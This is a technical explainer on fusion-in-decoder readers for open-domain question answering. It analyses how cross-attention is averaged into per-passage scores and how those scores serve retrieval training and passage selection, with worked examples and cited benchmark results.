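# Cross-attention scores in fusion-in-decoder readers as a measure of what each passage contributes to an answer

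## How a fusion-in-decoder reader uses its passages

Fusion-in-decoder (FiD) is a neural network design for answering a question from many text passages at once. Izacard and Grave of Facebook AI Research introduced it in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). As a FiD model writes its answer, it computes numbers for every piece of input text that govern how much each piece feeds into the next word. Researchers have since averaged these numbers into one score per passage, which they use to rank passages, train search components, discard text, and show users where an answer came from. Whether the score suits these uses depends first on how the model uses its passages.

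### Retriever and reader

In open-domain question answering, a system receives a factual question, such as "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", and has to find the answer in a large collection of text without being told which document contains it. Most systems use a retriever to pick candidate passages from the collection and a reader to write the answer from the question and those passages.

FiD experiments often use a retriever called DPR, which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues presented in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). They split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained two networks, one to turn a passage into a vector of 768 numbers and one to do the same for a question. The retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. This is fast because the passage vectors can be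 computed and indexed in advance, but crude because the dot product is the only comparison between question and passage. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google search queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, and at least one of the top 100 for 85.4%. A reader that can take 100 passages instead of 20 therefore has a chance to find the answer in its passages for another 7 percent of the questions.

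The other recurring benchmark is TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia and quiz-league websites. Researchers score both benchmarks by exact match (EM), the share of questions for which the predicted answer matches an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. A correct answer counts as wrong if its wording is not among the accepted answers. The Natural Questions test set has 3,610 questions, so one percentage point of EM equals about 36 questions.

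Exact match does not show where an answer came from. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that scoring only the final answer does not distinguish between a retriever that never found the evidence and a reader that ignored it. A developer would repair a different component in each case. Even when the answer is correct and a good passage is among the hundred retrieved, the reader may not have used that passage. T5, the language model from which FiD readers usually start, holds many facts in its weights (its parametric memory). An 11-billion-parameter T5 with no passages reached 36.6 EM on Natural Questions, according to figures that Izacard and Grave cite. FiD readers are much smaller and presumably hold fewer facts, but they can still answer some questions from memory. Users who want to check an answer also need to know which passages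 to read, because they will not read all ten thousand words.

### From a hundred passages to one answer

T5 is an encoder-decoder Transformer. Its encoder turns a text into one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and its decoder writes an output one token at a time, using those vectors. Izacard and Grave took the base (220 million parameters) and large (770 million) versions and changed how the passages reach the decoder.

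The system builds a separate input for each retrieved passage. Each input contains the question, the title of the Wikipedia article and the text of the passage, in that order, with a short label before each. Izacard and Grave truncated each input to 250 tokens.

The encoder processes each input separately. Its main operation is self-attention, which the T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the rest. After a dozen layers, the vector for a date in a passage carries information about the surrounding sentence and the question. Self-attention compares every token in an input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of an input's length but only in proportion to the number of separate inputs. A hundred inputs of 250 tokens need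 6.25 million comparisons per attention head and layer, while a single input of 25,000 tokens would need 625 million.

Next, the system stacks the hundred encoder outputs into one long matrix $X$, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the model's vectors (768 in the base model, 1,024 in the large one). At full length $X$ has 25,000 rows. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, write the whole reader in one line:

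$$a = D\big([\,E(\tilde{p}_1);\ \ldots;\ E(\tilde{p}_n)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ is passage $i$ with the question and title attached, $E$ is the encoder, the semicolons stand for stacking, $D$ is the decoder and $a$ is the answer.

The decoder begins from a fixed start symbol and, in these experiments, takes the most probable token at every step. Each of its layers (12 in the base model, 24 in the large one) has three parts. Self-attention mixes in the answer tokens generated so far, cross-attention mixes in the rows of $X$, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Only cross-attention reads the passages directly, so it is the natural place to start when tracing an answer to its source.

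Training uses only questions and their answers. The loss falls as the reference answer becomes more probable, and no label marks the passage that contains it, so any skill the reader has at separating useful passages from useless ones comes from that signal alone. The skill also depends on training with many passages. Izacard and Grave trained a reader on 5 passages per question and tested it with 100. It scored 37.8 EM on the Natural Questions development set, against 46.5 for a reader trained on 100. Training the first reader for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0.

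On the test sets, the base model reached 48.2 EM on Natural Questions and 65.0 on TriviaQA, and the large model reached 51.4 and 67.6. The best earlier systems in the comparison reached 44.5 and 57.9. Moving from 10 to 100 passages added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, while most extractive readers (which copy a span out of a passage) peaked at around 10 to 20. Izacard and Grave take this as evidence that the model is good at combining information from several passages. That may be true, but a longer list also contains the answer more often, as the DPR figures show, so a reader that only found the one good passage among a hundred would improve too. The comparison with extractive readers does show that FiD handles the additional irrelevant passages better than they do.

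### The cross-attention step

The arrangement goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer: the decoder supplies "queries", and the encoder's output supplies "keys" and "values". Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, write out the equations for FiD. In slightly adapted notation, let $x_j$ be the encoder's vector for token $j$, where $j$ runs over all tokens of all passages, and let $h_i$ be the decoder's vector at answer position $i$, just after self-attention. One attention head in one layer computes

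$$q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i), \qquad k_j = W_K\,x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,x_j$$

$$\alpha_{i,j} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = e^{\alpha_{i,j}} \Big/ \sum_{t} e^{\alpha_{i,t}} \quad \text{(with } t \text{ running over all tokens, like } j\text{)}$$

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad h_i' = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i$$

The model learns the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in training, and each head has its own set. The function norm rescales a vector, and T5 applies it to the layer's input. The query $q_i$ encodes what to match at decoder position $i$, the key $k_j$ is what the query is matched against, and the value $v_j$ is what token $j$ contributes if the match is good. The dot product of the query and key is the attention logit $\alpha_{i,j}$, which can be positive or negative. Many Transformers divide this logit by the square root of the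 vectors' dimension, but the equations for FiD do not include that factor. The softmax turns the logits into attention weights $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$, which are positive and sum to one over every token of every passage. Each head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by $W_O$. The layer then adds the outputs of all heads to its original input, a step called the residual connection.

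The softmax makes each token's attention weight a share of a fixed total, so the weight depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the passage containing the first token is removed and the other two logits stay the same, the remaining weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

The softmax makes the attention weights add up to one even if all hundred passages are off topic and the answer comes from parametric memory. The model can still use that memory because the residual connection carries $h_i$ through the layer to the feed-forward networks, whatever cross-attention adds to it. What cross-attention adds depends on the values as well as the weights. A token with a large weight adds little if $W_O v_j$ is a short vector, and two tokens with equal weights can push the answer in opposite directions.

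The question reaches the decoder only through the encoder. At the first answer position, the first layer therefore computes the same query for every question, and any difference in how much it attends to each passage must come from the keys. From the second layer on, $h_i$ contains information from all the passages, so the logit of a token in one passage can change when another passage changes.

The base model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so each answer token has 144 sets of attention weights over up to 25,000 input tokens, or about 3.6 million weights. The passage score is one way to summarize these weights.

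### Separate encoding and passage order

The encoder processes each passage separately, so a passage's rows of $X$ are the same whether it is encoded alone or with ninety-nine others. Removing a passage means deleting its rows and leaving the rest unchanged. Removal experiments therefore take little compute, and they are easier to interpret because any change in the answer must arise in the decoder. The drawback is that the encoder cannot combine information from two passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace, the decoder's layers have to connect them.

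The encoder processes each passage separately, together with a copy of the question, so a passage's encoding does not depend on the other passages. Within that input, any token's vector may carry information from other tokens, including those of the question, so a high cross-attention weight on one word does not show that the word itself mattered.

*RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about rarely mentioned facts, contrasts FiD with decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots. FiD encodes each passage with the question and joins the outputs, while a decoder-only model receives the passages and the question as one sequence. In that sequence, a token's vector can depend on everything before it, so attention to the seventh passage may draw on information from the third, and deleting the third changes the vectors of all that follow. Some encoder-decoder readers also mix information between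 passages. In *FiE*, Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022) let passages exchange information inside the encoder through shared global vectors, and they beat the previous best result on Natural Questions by 2.5 EM with a quarter of the parameters. Arguments that rely on separate encoding do not apply to their model.

The order of the passages has no effect on the answer either. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) explains that if a Transformer has no position signals, shuffling its input shuffles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. T5 supplies position signals by adding a learned number to each self-attention logit, based on the distance between the two tokens. In FiD's encoder, these distances exist only within a single input, so they don't reflect where a passage falls in the list. T5 adds no position term to the cross-attention logits. Shuffling the passages therefore reorders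 the rows of $X$, but each row keeps its logit and its value, so the weighted sum over $j$ stays the same. Akimoto and colleagues accordingly used no special passage order in training or testing.

The reader therefore never receives the rank the retriever gave to a passage. If highly ranked passages draw more attention, the reason is their text. This inference would be unsafe for a long prompt, where position itself matters. Tang and colleagues list among the problems of long contexts the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which language models tend to make poor use of material far from either end. The retriever's ranking affects FiD only by determining which passages the reader receives.

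### FiD in 2026

Most systems that combine retrieval with a language model no longer use this design. In their November 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues call joining the question and passages in the prompt the default, because it needs no change to the architecture and works with any model that accepts a longer prompt. They list FiD as the option for combining evidence at the encoder level. FiD remains a standard point of comparison, and *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval-augmented models, includes it among the methods it tests.

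Researchers are still developing encoder-decoder readers. In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) built a system called INTRA on T5Gemma2, a recent successor to T5. INTRA encodes each passage once, without the question, and reuses the stored vectors for every later query. FiD cannot do this because it encodes each passage together with the question, so it must encode a hundred passages again for each new question. Hoffer and colleagues add that openly available encoder-decoder models are currently scarcer and weaker than decoder-only ones.

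## How attention is turned into one score per passage

In the December 2020 paper that sets out the cross-attention equations above, Izacard and Grave proposed reducing a FiD reader's cross-attention to one number per passage. They wanted to train a retriever without labels showing which passages were relevant, so they used the reader's attention instead. They hypothesized that the more the decoder attends to a passage's tokens, the more relevant the passage is to the question. There are several ways to total attention over a passage, and later papers changed almost every step of the calculation. Some of these changes can change which of two passages scores higher.

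### The average-logit score

The score uses attention logits, not attention weights, and takes them only from the first answer position. Izacard and Grave average a passage's logits over its tokens, all heads and all layers:

$$G(p) = \frac{1}{|T_p|\,L\,M}\;\sum_{j \in T_p}\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\alpha^{(l,m)}_{0,j}$$

Here $T_p$ is the set of tokens in the input for passage $p$, $|T_p|$ is the number of tokens in that set, $L$ is the number of decoder layers and $M$ is the number of heads in each layer. The term $\alpha^{(l,m)}_{0,j}$ is the logit for token $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$, where index 0 is the first answer position. For a full input of 250 tokens in the base model, the score is the average of 250 × 12 × 12 = 36,000 logits. The code that Facebook released for FiD stores the logits before the softmax and averages them in the same way, skipping only the padding that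 fills short inputs up to a common length.

The score is computed before the reader has written any of the answer. The first token often determines the rest of a short factual answer, but it may determine very little of a longer one. Izacard and Grave also used NarrativeQA, which contains questions about books and film scripts with answers averaging about five words. The reference answer to a question about what Mark does with his radio station starts with "He", which a reader could choose without any passage. Training a retriever on the score still raised ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) from 30.3 to 32.0 on this dataset. The decoder may therefore already collect information about the rest of the answer at the first position, though the gain is small.

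The formula has a simpler form. Each logit is the dot product of a query with $W_K x_j$, and all decoder layers read the same encoder vectors $x_j$. Averaging is linear, so the average can move inside the dot product:

$$G(p) = u \cdot \bar{x}_p, \qquad u = \frac{1}{L\,M}\sum_{l,m} \big(W_K^{(l,m)}\big)^{\!\top} q_0^{(l,m)}, \qquad \bar{x}_p = \frac{1}{|T_p|}\sum_{j \in T_p} x_j$$

The 36,000 logits reduce to one dot product between two 768-dimensional vectors. DPR also scores a passage with a dot product, but $\bar{x}_p$, unlike DPR's passage vector, comes from encoding the passage together with the question. The shared dot-product form may be one reason a retriever can learn to approximate the score fairly well.

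The simpler form also shows how a passage's score depends on the other passages in the list, which Izacard and Grave mention. The other passages affect $u$, through the queries of the second and later decoder layers, but not $\bar{x}_p$. Replacing one passage can therefore change the scores of the other ninety-nine for the same question, and even their order.

### Logits and weights

Attention weights can rank passages differently from logits. Suppose a reader with one layer and one head receives two passages. Passage A has two tokens, with logits 4 and 0. Passage B has four tokens, each with logit 2.5. The mean logit is 2 for A and 2.5 for B, so Izacard and Grave's score ranks B first.

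The exponentials of these logits are 54.6 and 1 for the tokens of A and 12.2 for each token of B. Dividing by the total of 104.3 gives weights of 0.52 and 0.01 for the tokens of A and 0.12 for each token of B. The weights add up to 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, so A receives more attention.

The disagreement comes from A's second token, which halves A's mean logit but has almost no effect on its share of the weights. If that token's logit fell from 0 to −6, A's mean logit would drop from 2 to −1, while its share of the weights would stay at 0.53. The average-logit score is thus sensitive to differences among tokens that add almost nothing to the decoder's output. It is also not sensitive enough to a single strong match. Logits of 4 and 0 have the same mean as logits of 2 and 2, but the first pair receives nearly four times as much weight when each pair competes with the same other tokens.

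Logits also lack a fixed zero. Adding 10 to every logit in a head raises every passage's mean by 10 but leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences. Passages for the same question keep their order, since their scores all rise together, but scores for different questions aren't comparable, and a 2.5 for one question may mean less attention than a 2 for another. One of Izacard and Grave's experiments is consistent with this. A retriever trained to reproduce the raw scores found a passage containing the answer among its top five for 46.5% of questions, compared with 64.7% for one trained on the scores' relative sizes within each question.

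Heads can also differ in scale. A head whose logits range from −20 to 20 affects the average far more than one whose logits range from −1 to 1. Attention weights put all heads on the same scale because each head's weights sum to one.

Repeated text also affects the two measures differently. If the list contains passage B twice, A's share of the weights falls from 0.53 to 0.36. Each copy of B gets 0.32, less than the single copy did, but together they get 0.64. The mean logits stay at 2 and 2.5 in this one-layer example. In a full decoder they could shift slightly, because the second copy changes the queries of later layers.

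### How much the averaging rule matters

Izacard and Grave compared their default with five alternatives, each changing one part of the calculation. For each rule, they scored the passages that BM25 (a standard keyword-matching method) had retrieved for Natural Questions, trained a retriever on the scores and used it to retrieve new passages. The table gives the share of validation questions for which at least one of the top 5, 20 or 100 new passages contained the answer, and the full system's EM.

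| Rule | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens, layers and heads, first answer token (default) | 64.7 | 76.4 | 84.3 | 46.8 |
| Maximum over the passage's tokens | 61.2 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 46.0 |
| Mean over all answer tokens | 63.5 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 45.8 |
| Last six decoder layers only | 64.1 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum over layers | 63.9 | 75.5 | 83.7 | 46.5 |
| Maximum over heads | 64.2 | 76.1 | 83.9 | 46.8 |

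The default has the highest score in every column, though it is tied in EM. Three of the five alternatives are within a point of it throughout. BM25, the starting retriever, had the answer in its top 20 passages for 59.3% of questions and led to 41.2 EM, so even the weakest rule in the table produced a much better retriever.

Taking the maximum over tokens hurt retrieval most, lowering top-5 performance by 3.5 points. A maximum depends on one token out of a couple of hundred, and a token can have a high logit for reasons unrelated to the question. A mean over the whole input is steadier. A good match can also raise many logits at once, because the encoder spreads information about the passage over many tokens.

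Averaging over all answer tokens gave the lowest EM, one point below the default. Izacard and Grave don't explain why the first token alone works better. One likely reason is that the queries at later positions include the answer so far. Once the reader has written "New", it may need little help from the passages to write "York", and the logits at that position may favour any passage that mentions the city. The retriever also works from the question alone, and at the first position the decoder has no earlier answer tokens to use either.

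These figures measure each rule only indirectly, through the retriever trained on its scores. The retriever learns from a softmax over the passage scores, so the gaps between scores affect it as well as their order. A rule that spreads the scores more widely gives the retriever a target more concentrated on a few passages, and the maximum over tokens may have done worse for that reason rather than because it ranks passages badly. The retriever also learns from thousands of questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. Two rules could therefore train equally good retrievers and still disagree about which passage ranks first for a given answer. Such a disagreement would matter much more to a user who wants to know the source of one answer than to a developer building a search component.

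All six rules use logits. The comparison therefore leaves open whether attention weights would have done better or worse.

### Adding up the weights

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval as Attention*, used attention weights to score documents. Their system, ReAtt, uses a single T5 model as both retriever and reader. The first half of its encoder processes questions and documents separately, and attention between the two in the next layer gives the retrieval score. To train that attention, they needed a measure of how useful each document was to the decoder. They call this measure the target attention.

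The calculation starts from the cross-attention logits at the first answer position, as in Izacard and Grave's score, but only from the last decoder layer. After the softmax, adding up the weights within each document gives its share for one head, and averaging the shares over the $M$ heads gives the final number:

$$P(p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}^{(L,m)}_{0,j}$$

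The results are positive and sum to one over the passages, so they can be used directly as the target distribution for training the retriever. In the example, they are 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B. Izacard and Grave instead apply a softmax to the mean logits, which gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The two targets would therefore train a retriever to rank A and B in opposite orders.

Shares have a practical advantage over mean logits because a share of zero means no attention. For each question, Jiang and colleagues also train the retrieval attention on documents from other questions in the same batch. They assume the target attention for these documents is zero, so they don't have to run the reader on them. Mean logits have no equivalent value, since a logit of zero is just a number between the positive and negative ones.

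A score taken from a single layer leaves out the attention in other layers. By the last layer, the decoder has already read the passages many times, and its query contains information from them. A passage that supplied the answer in an earlier layer may therefore receive little attention in the last one, while an average over all layers would still include the earlier attention. Jiang and colleagues tried other versions of the target attention and found similar performance, in line with the small differences in Izacard and Grave's comparison. Differences between layers matter more when researchers use the score to discard passages, as discussed in a separate section below.

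When heads disagree, averaging their attention shares can let a third passage change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose one head gives passages A and B shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A leads on average, by 0.55 to 0.45. If a new passage C takes 90% of the first head's attention and none of the second's, without changing the logits of A and B, their shares in the first head shrink to 0.08 and 0.02. Their shares in the second head stay the same, so B now leads by 0.36 to 0.19. The order changes because each head's shares shrink by a different factor. Within a single head, a new passage cannot change the ratio between two others unless it changes their logits. Averaging logits instead of shares avoids this effect.

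The retrieval side of the same system shows how strongly heads can differ. Jiang and colleagues measured how well question-to-document attention in T5-large's encoder matched the benchmark's relevance labels before they trained the model themselves. Only four heads had a noticeable correlation, and the best reached 0.137. When they let the model learn how much weight to give each head, with a setting that favours a few heads over many, one head always ended up with most of the weight. These were encoder heads, so the result doesn't carry over directly to cross-attention. For the average-logit score, taking the maximum or the mean over heads led to the same EM.

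### Correcting for the size of the values

Attention weights do not reflect the length of the value vectors. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, built this length into the score for their system of the same name, a FiD reader with up to 11 billion parameters that trains together with its retriever. They measure each token by

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j\,\lVert v_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert v_j \rVert_2$ is the length (or norm) of the token's value vector. They then average this quantity over heads, layers and tokens to get a score for each document.

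In the example, suppose that the value vectors in passage A have length 0.5 and those in B have length 1. Multiplying the summed weights by these lengths gives 0.27 for A and 0.47 for B. This reverses the order again, putting B ahead as it was under mean logits. A now scores lower because its value vectors are shorter, not because of its second token, which lowered its score under mean logits.

The sum of these quantities over a passage has a precise meaning. The passage adds the vector $\sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j v_j$ to the head's weighted average, and by the triangle inequality

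$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j v_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

So the sum is an upper limit on the length of what the passage adds. It equals that length when all the value vectors point the same way. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the true length can be much smaller, even zero. The measure also leaves out the matrix $W_O$, which can stretch some directions and shrink others before the result reaches the rest of the decoder. Even a long vector may not favor any particular answer. The correction brings the score closer to what the reader computes, but the score still doesn't measure the passage's effect on the answer.

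Izacard and colleagues describe the results as slightly stronger than those of the original score. Their version replaces logits with weights and also adds the norms, so the improvement may come from either change. The argument for the norms concerns what each token contributes to the output, but the test measures how well a retriever learns from the score. A better retriever is therefore good evidence that the new score ranks passages well, but much weaker evidence that it describes the computation more accurately.

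In this example, the order of the passages also depends on whether the score adds or averages over tokens. The paper describes an average. Dividing A's 0.27 by its two tokens and B's 0.47 by its four gives 0.133 and 0.117, which ranks A above B again. The documentation for Facebook Research's *Atlas* code lists this method under the internal name "evalnormsum", which suggests a sum somewhere in the calculation, so anyone who reuses the score should check which version they have.

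Average weights are also very small. With 40 passages of 200 tokens each, the average token has a weight of 1/8,000. A plain softmax over such scores gives all passages almost equal shares, such as 50.4% for A and 49.6% for B. The code therefore divides the scores by a temperature, 0.01 by default, before the softmax, which changes these shares to 84% and 16%. The temperature doesn't change the order of the passages, but the apparent confidence comes mostly from this setting, which the developer chose.

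The following table collects the results for the two passages, with value lengths of 0.5 in A and 1 in B.

| Score | A | B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 2.0 | 2.5 | How well the passage's tokens match the decoder's query on average |
| Largest logit | 4.0 | 2.5 | How well the best-matching token does |
| Summed weights | 0.53 | 0.47 | The passage's share of all attention |
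| Summed weights × value lengths | 0.27 | 0.47 | The most that the passage can add to the head's output |
| Mean of weight × value length | 0.133 | 0.117 | The same limit, divided by the number of tokens |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. The mean logit suits a search for passages that fit the question as a whole, and the largest logit suits a search for a single striking detail. The summed weights show how the decoder divided its attention, but tracing what entered the decoder's vectors also requires the value lengths. None of the five rows measures how the answer changes when a passage is removed.

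### Passage length and the repeated question

The passages in the example differ in length because length affects the score. If every token in a list had the same logit, a passage of 200 tokens would have twice the summed weight of a passage of 100. Using the mean removes this advantage but penalizes long passages with one good sentence. For example, a passage consisting of a single 20-token sentence with a logit of 4 per token has a mean logit of 4. If the passage also contains 80 tokens with a logit of 0, the mean drops to 0.8, while the sum of the exponentials, which determines the passage's share of the weights, rises by only 7%.

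In most FiD experiments, it makes little difference whether a passage's attention scores are summed or averaged, because the Wikipedia passages are all about 100 words long. The choice matters more with other collections. Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023), in *Scaling Down, LiTting Up*, used attention scores to reorder search results on a range of datasets. They limited each question and passage to 150 tokens on one group of datasets and 300 on another, where questions and passages were longer. Summed and mean scores would have differed more on the second group.

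Izacard and Grave average over the whole input, including the question and the article title, and Facebook's code has no step that removes these tokens. With a hundred passages, the decoder therefore has a hundred copies of the question to attend to, and it probably needs some of that attention to get the content of the question. The attention score for a question token in the input for passage 37 is the same whether the decoder is drawing on what that token's vector holds about the passage or only on the question, which any of the other copies might have supplied equally well.

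The copies of the question can distort a mean even if they carry no information about the passages. Suppose the question has 15 tokens with a logit of −1 in every input, and two passages, one with 135 tokens of text and the other with 35, both have an average text logit of 2. The longer passage scores 1.7 and the shorter one 1.1. Their texts match the query equally well, but the question makes up a larger part of the shorter input and lowers its mean more.

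Tamber and colleagues dealt with this by removing the question from the score. They started from the Atlas version, which uses attention weights and value lengths, and set the scores of all tokens before the passage text to zero. They report that this improved the ranking but don't say by how much. Excluding these tokens makes sense for judging relevance, since the question is the same for every passage. But there is a case for keeping them when predicting the effect of removing a passage, because they are removed with it, along with any information about the passage in their vectors.

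## Relevance: how well the score finds passages that hold the answer

Izacard and Grave proposed the score as a stand-in for relevance, and much of the later work has tested it as one. A passage is relevant to a question if it contains or entails a correct answer. Relevance depends only on the question and the passage, so researchers can judge it without examining the reader model.

### Answer strings and human labels

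Judging a hundred passages per question by hand takes a lot of work, so many experiments count a passage as relevant if its text contains an accepted answer. Izacard and Grave illustrate the problem with the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" The answer is London, so a sentence reporting that she died in London in 1852 counts as relevant, although it doesn't give her birthplace. The problem is worse with very short answers. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *RFiD*, give the example of "2", which appears in many passages by chance. They also describe the opposite error, in which a passage that only calls a player "Messi" counts as irrelevant because the accepted answer is "Lionel Messi".

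Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, trained a separate model to classify whether a passage supports a given answer. People who checked its classifications found that 95% were correct. The model often correctly rejected passages that contained the answer string but no evidence for it.

Human labels avoid these accidents but are incomplete. Natural Questions annotators marked evidence only in certain articles, so a passage elsewhere in Wikipedia that states the same fact has no label. Labels can also be coarse, as in KILT, a collection of benchmarks that require factual knowledge, where they mark whole Wikipedia pages rather than passages.

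Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well different relevance labels predict a reader's success. They gave a small FiD reader 50 BM25 passages per question and compared the share of passages that each kind of label marked as relevant with the quality of the reader's answer. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On Natural Questions, tau was 0.35 for labels based on answer strings, 0.16 for the KILT labels, and 0.53 for labels based on whether the reader answered correctly when given the passage alone.

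Human labels did worse than string matching, perhaps because Salemi and Zamani counted every passage from a labeled page as relevant, and most passages on a page probably don't hold the answer. More importantly, even the better labels agree only loosely with what the reader gets right. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) similarly reports a small positive correlation between a document's topical relevance and its usefulness to the model. The correlation shrank as the number of documents grew, and FiD readers often receive a hundred.

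### Ten passages out of a hundred

Izacard and Grave first tested whether the score could be used to choose a good short list of passages. Their reader reached 48.2 EM with 100 DPR passages per question. It reached 42.9 with only DPR's top 10, and 46.8 with the 10 passages that had the highest attention scores. Choosing by attention thus recovered 3.9 of the 5.3 points lost by using DPR's top 10.

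Selecting the ten passages with the highest attention scores does not reduce the number of passages the reader must encode, because the scores exist only after it has encoded all hundred and begun to decode. At that point, finishing the answer from the full list is more accurate than using only the ten. The ten passages could still help a person check the answer.

DPR's order is also fairly easy to beat, because DPR ranks passages by a single dot product, which is a crude comparison. A model trained to reorder passages would probably have beaten DPR too, but Izacard and Grave did not include one.

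EM also doesn't measure relevance directly. The same reader selected the ten passages and answered from them, so a passage that makes the right answer more likely can raise EM even if it contains no evidence. The reader can also answer some questions from memory, whichever ten passages it is given. The experiment is closer to a test of sufficiency, or whether the kept passages are enough to reproduce the answer, and it shows that the score usually keeps the passages the reader needs.

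### Training a retriever on the scores

Since the attention order comes too late to save work, Izacard and Grave trained a retriever to predict it. This is a form of distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower one. Their retriever uses BERT, an earlier Transformer encoder, to turn the question $q$ and each passage $p$ into vectors $E(q)$ and $E(p)$ of $d = 768$ numbers. It scores the passage by $S(p) = E(q)\cdot E(p)/\sqrt{d}$. Training turns the reader's scores $G(p)$ and the retriever's scores into two probability distributions over the question's passages and reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

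$$\tilde G(p) = \frac{e^{G(p)}}{\sum_{p'} e^{G(p')}}, \qquad \tilde S(p) = \frac{e^{S(p)}}{\sum_{p'} e^{S(p')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_p \tilde G(p)\,\log\frac{\tilde G(p)}{\tilde S(p)}$$

The loss is zero when the distributions match. For two passages with mean logits of 2 and 2.5, the target is 0.38 and 0.62. A retriever that gives them 0.5 each has a loss of 0.03, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.81.

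Izacard and Grave also tried a loss that uses only the order of each pair of passages and penalizes the retriever for getting it wrong. With the best version of this loss, the retriever found an answer in the top five passages for 60.3% of questions, compared with 64.7% with the KL loss. The gaps between attention scores may therefore carry useful information beyond the order. The KL loss may also do better because the factor $\tilde G(p)$ makes it give more weight to passages with high scores, while the pairwise loss gives the order of two useless passages as much weight as the order of the best two.

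A better retriever finds better passages, and a reader can learn more from those, so Izacard and Grave repeated the process in a loop of four steps:

1. Train the reader on the current passages.
2. Compute its attention score for each passage.
3. Train the retriever on those scores.
4. Use the new retriever to fetch new passages for every question.

In each round, the reader restarted from the original T5 weights, while the retriever continued from its weights in the previous round. The table shows results on the Natural Questions validation set for two sets of initial passages, one retrieved with BM25 and the other with a BERT model not trained for retrieval. "Top 20" is the share of questions with an answer string in the first 20 passages.

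| Round | Top 20, BERT start | EM, BERT start | Top 20, BM25 start | EM, BM25 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 59.3 | 41.2 |
| 1 | 32.2 | 16.9 | 76.4 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 28.6 | 80.4 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 39.3 | 80.0 | 46.2 |

With the BERT start, the first reader had little to work with, since even the top 100 passages contained an answer for only 12% of questions. For the other 88%, attention could at best favor passages on roughly the right subject. One round of training on these scores still raised the top-20 figure from 4.8% to 32.2%. Either the 12% were enough to learn from, or attention to related passages without the answer was useful too, but the experiment doesn't show which. On TriviaQA, four rounds raised EM from 9.7 to 62.3.

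On Natural Questions, training that started with passages retrieved by BERT ended at 39.3 EM, while training that started with BM25 passages reached a best of 47.9. The reader can score only the passages it receives, so a poor first list limits later rounds.

More rounds of training do not reliably help once the retriever is good. When training started from BM25, EM fell from 47.9 to 46.2 in the third round. Izacard and Grave do not explain the drop. Retrieval barely changed, so most of the loss probably came from the reader. Each round trained a new reader, so some of the difference may be due to chance in that training. On TriviaQA, EM rose slightly in the third round, from 67.5 to 67.7.

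The best results came from starting with DPR passages, which took the large reader to 54.4 EM on the Natural Questions test set and 72.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 51.4 and 67.6 for the original FiD. Starting with BM25 passages tests the score more cleanly, because DPR had already learned from labeled passages. The resulting retriever had an answer in its top 20 passages for 80.0% of Natural Questions test questions, compared with 79.4% for DPR in the same comparison. Attention scores thus replaced the relevance labels without any loss on this measure. Izacard and Grave doubt how much the measure shows, because of the Ada Lovelace problem, and put more trust in the EM of the whole system.

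A retriever may not need a score that accurately describes what the reader used. In *Atlas*, Izacard and colleagues compared several training targets for the retriever, including the attention score, the probability the reader gave the correct output when it saw each passage alone, and the drop in the correct output's probability when each passage was removed in turn. After fine-tuning on 64 examples per task, the average results over three tasks were 43.0 for attention, 45.7 for single passages and 43.7 for removal. With 1,024 examples, they were 51.4, 51.0 and 50.8.

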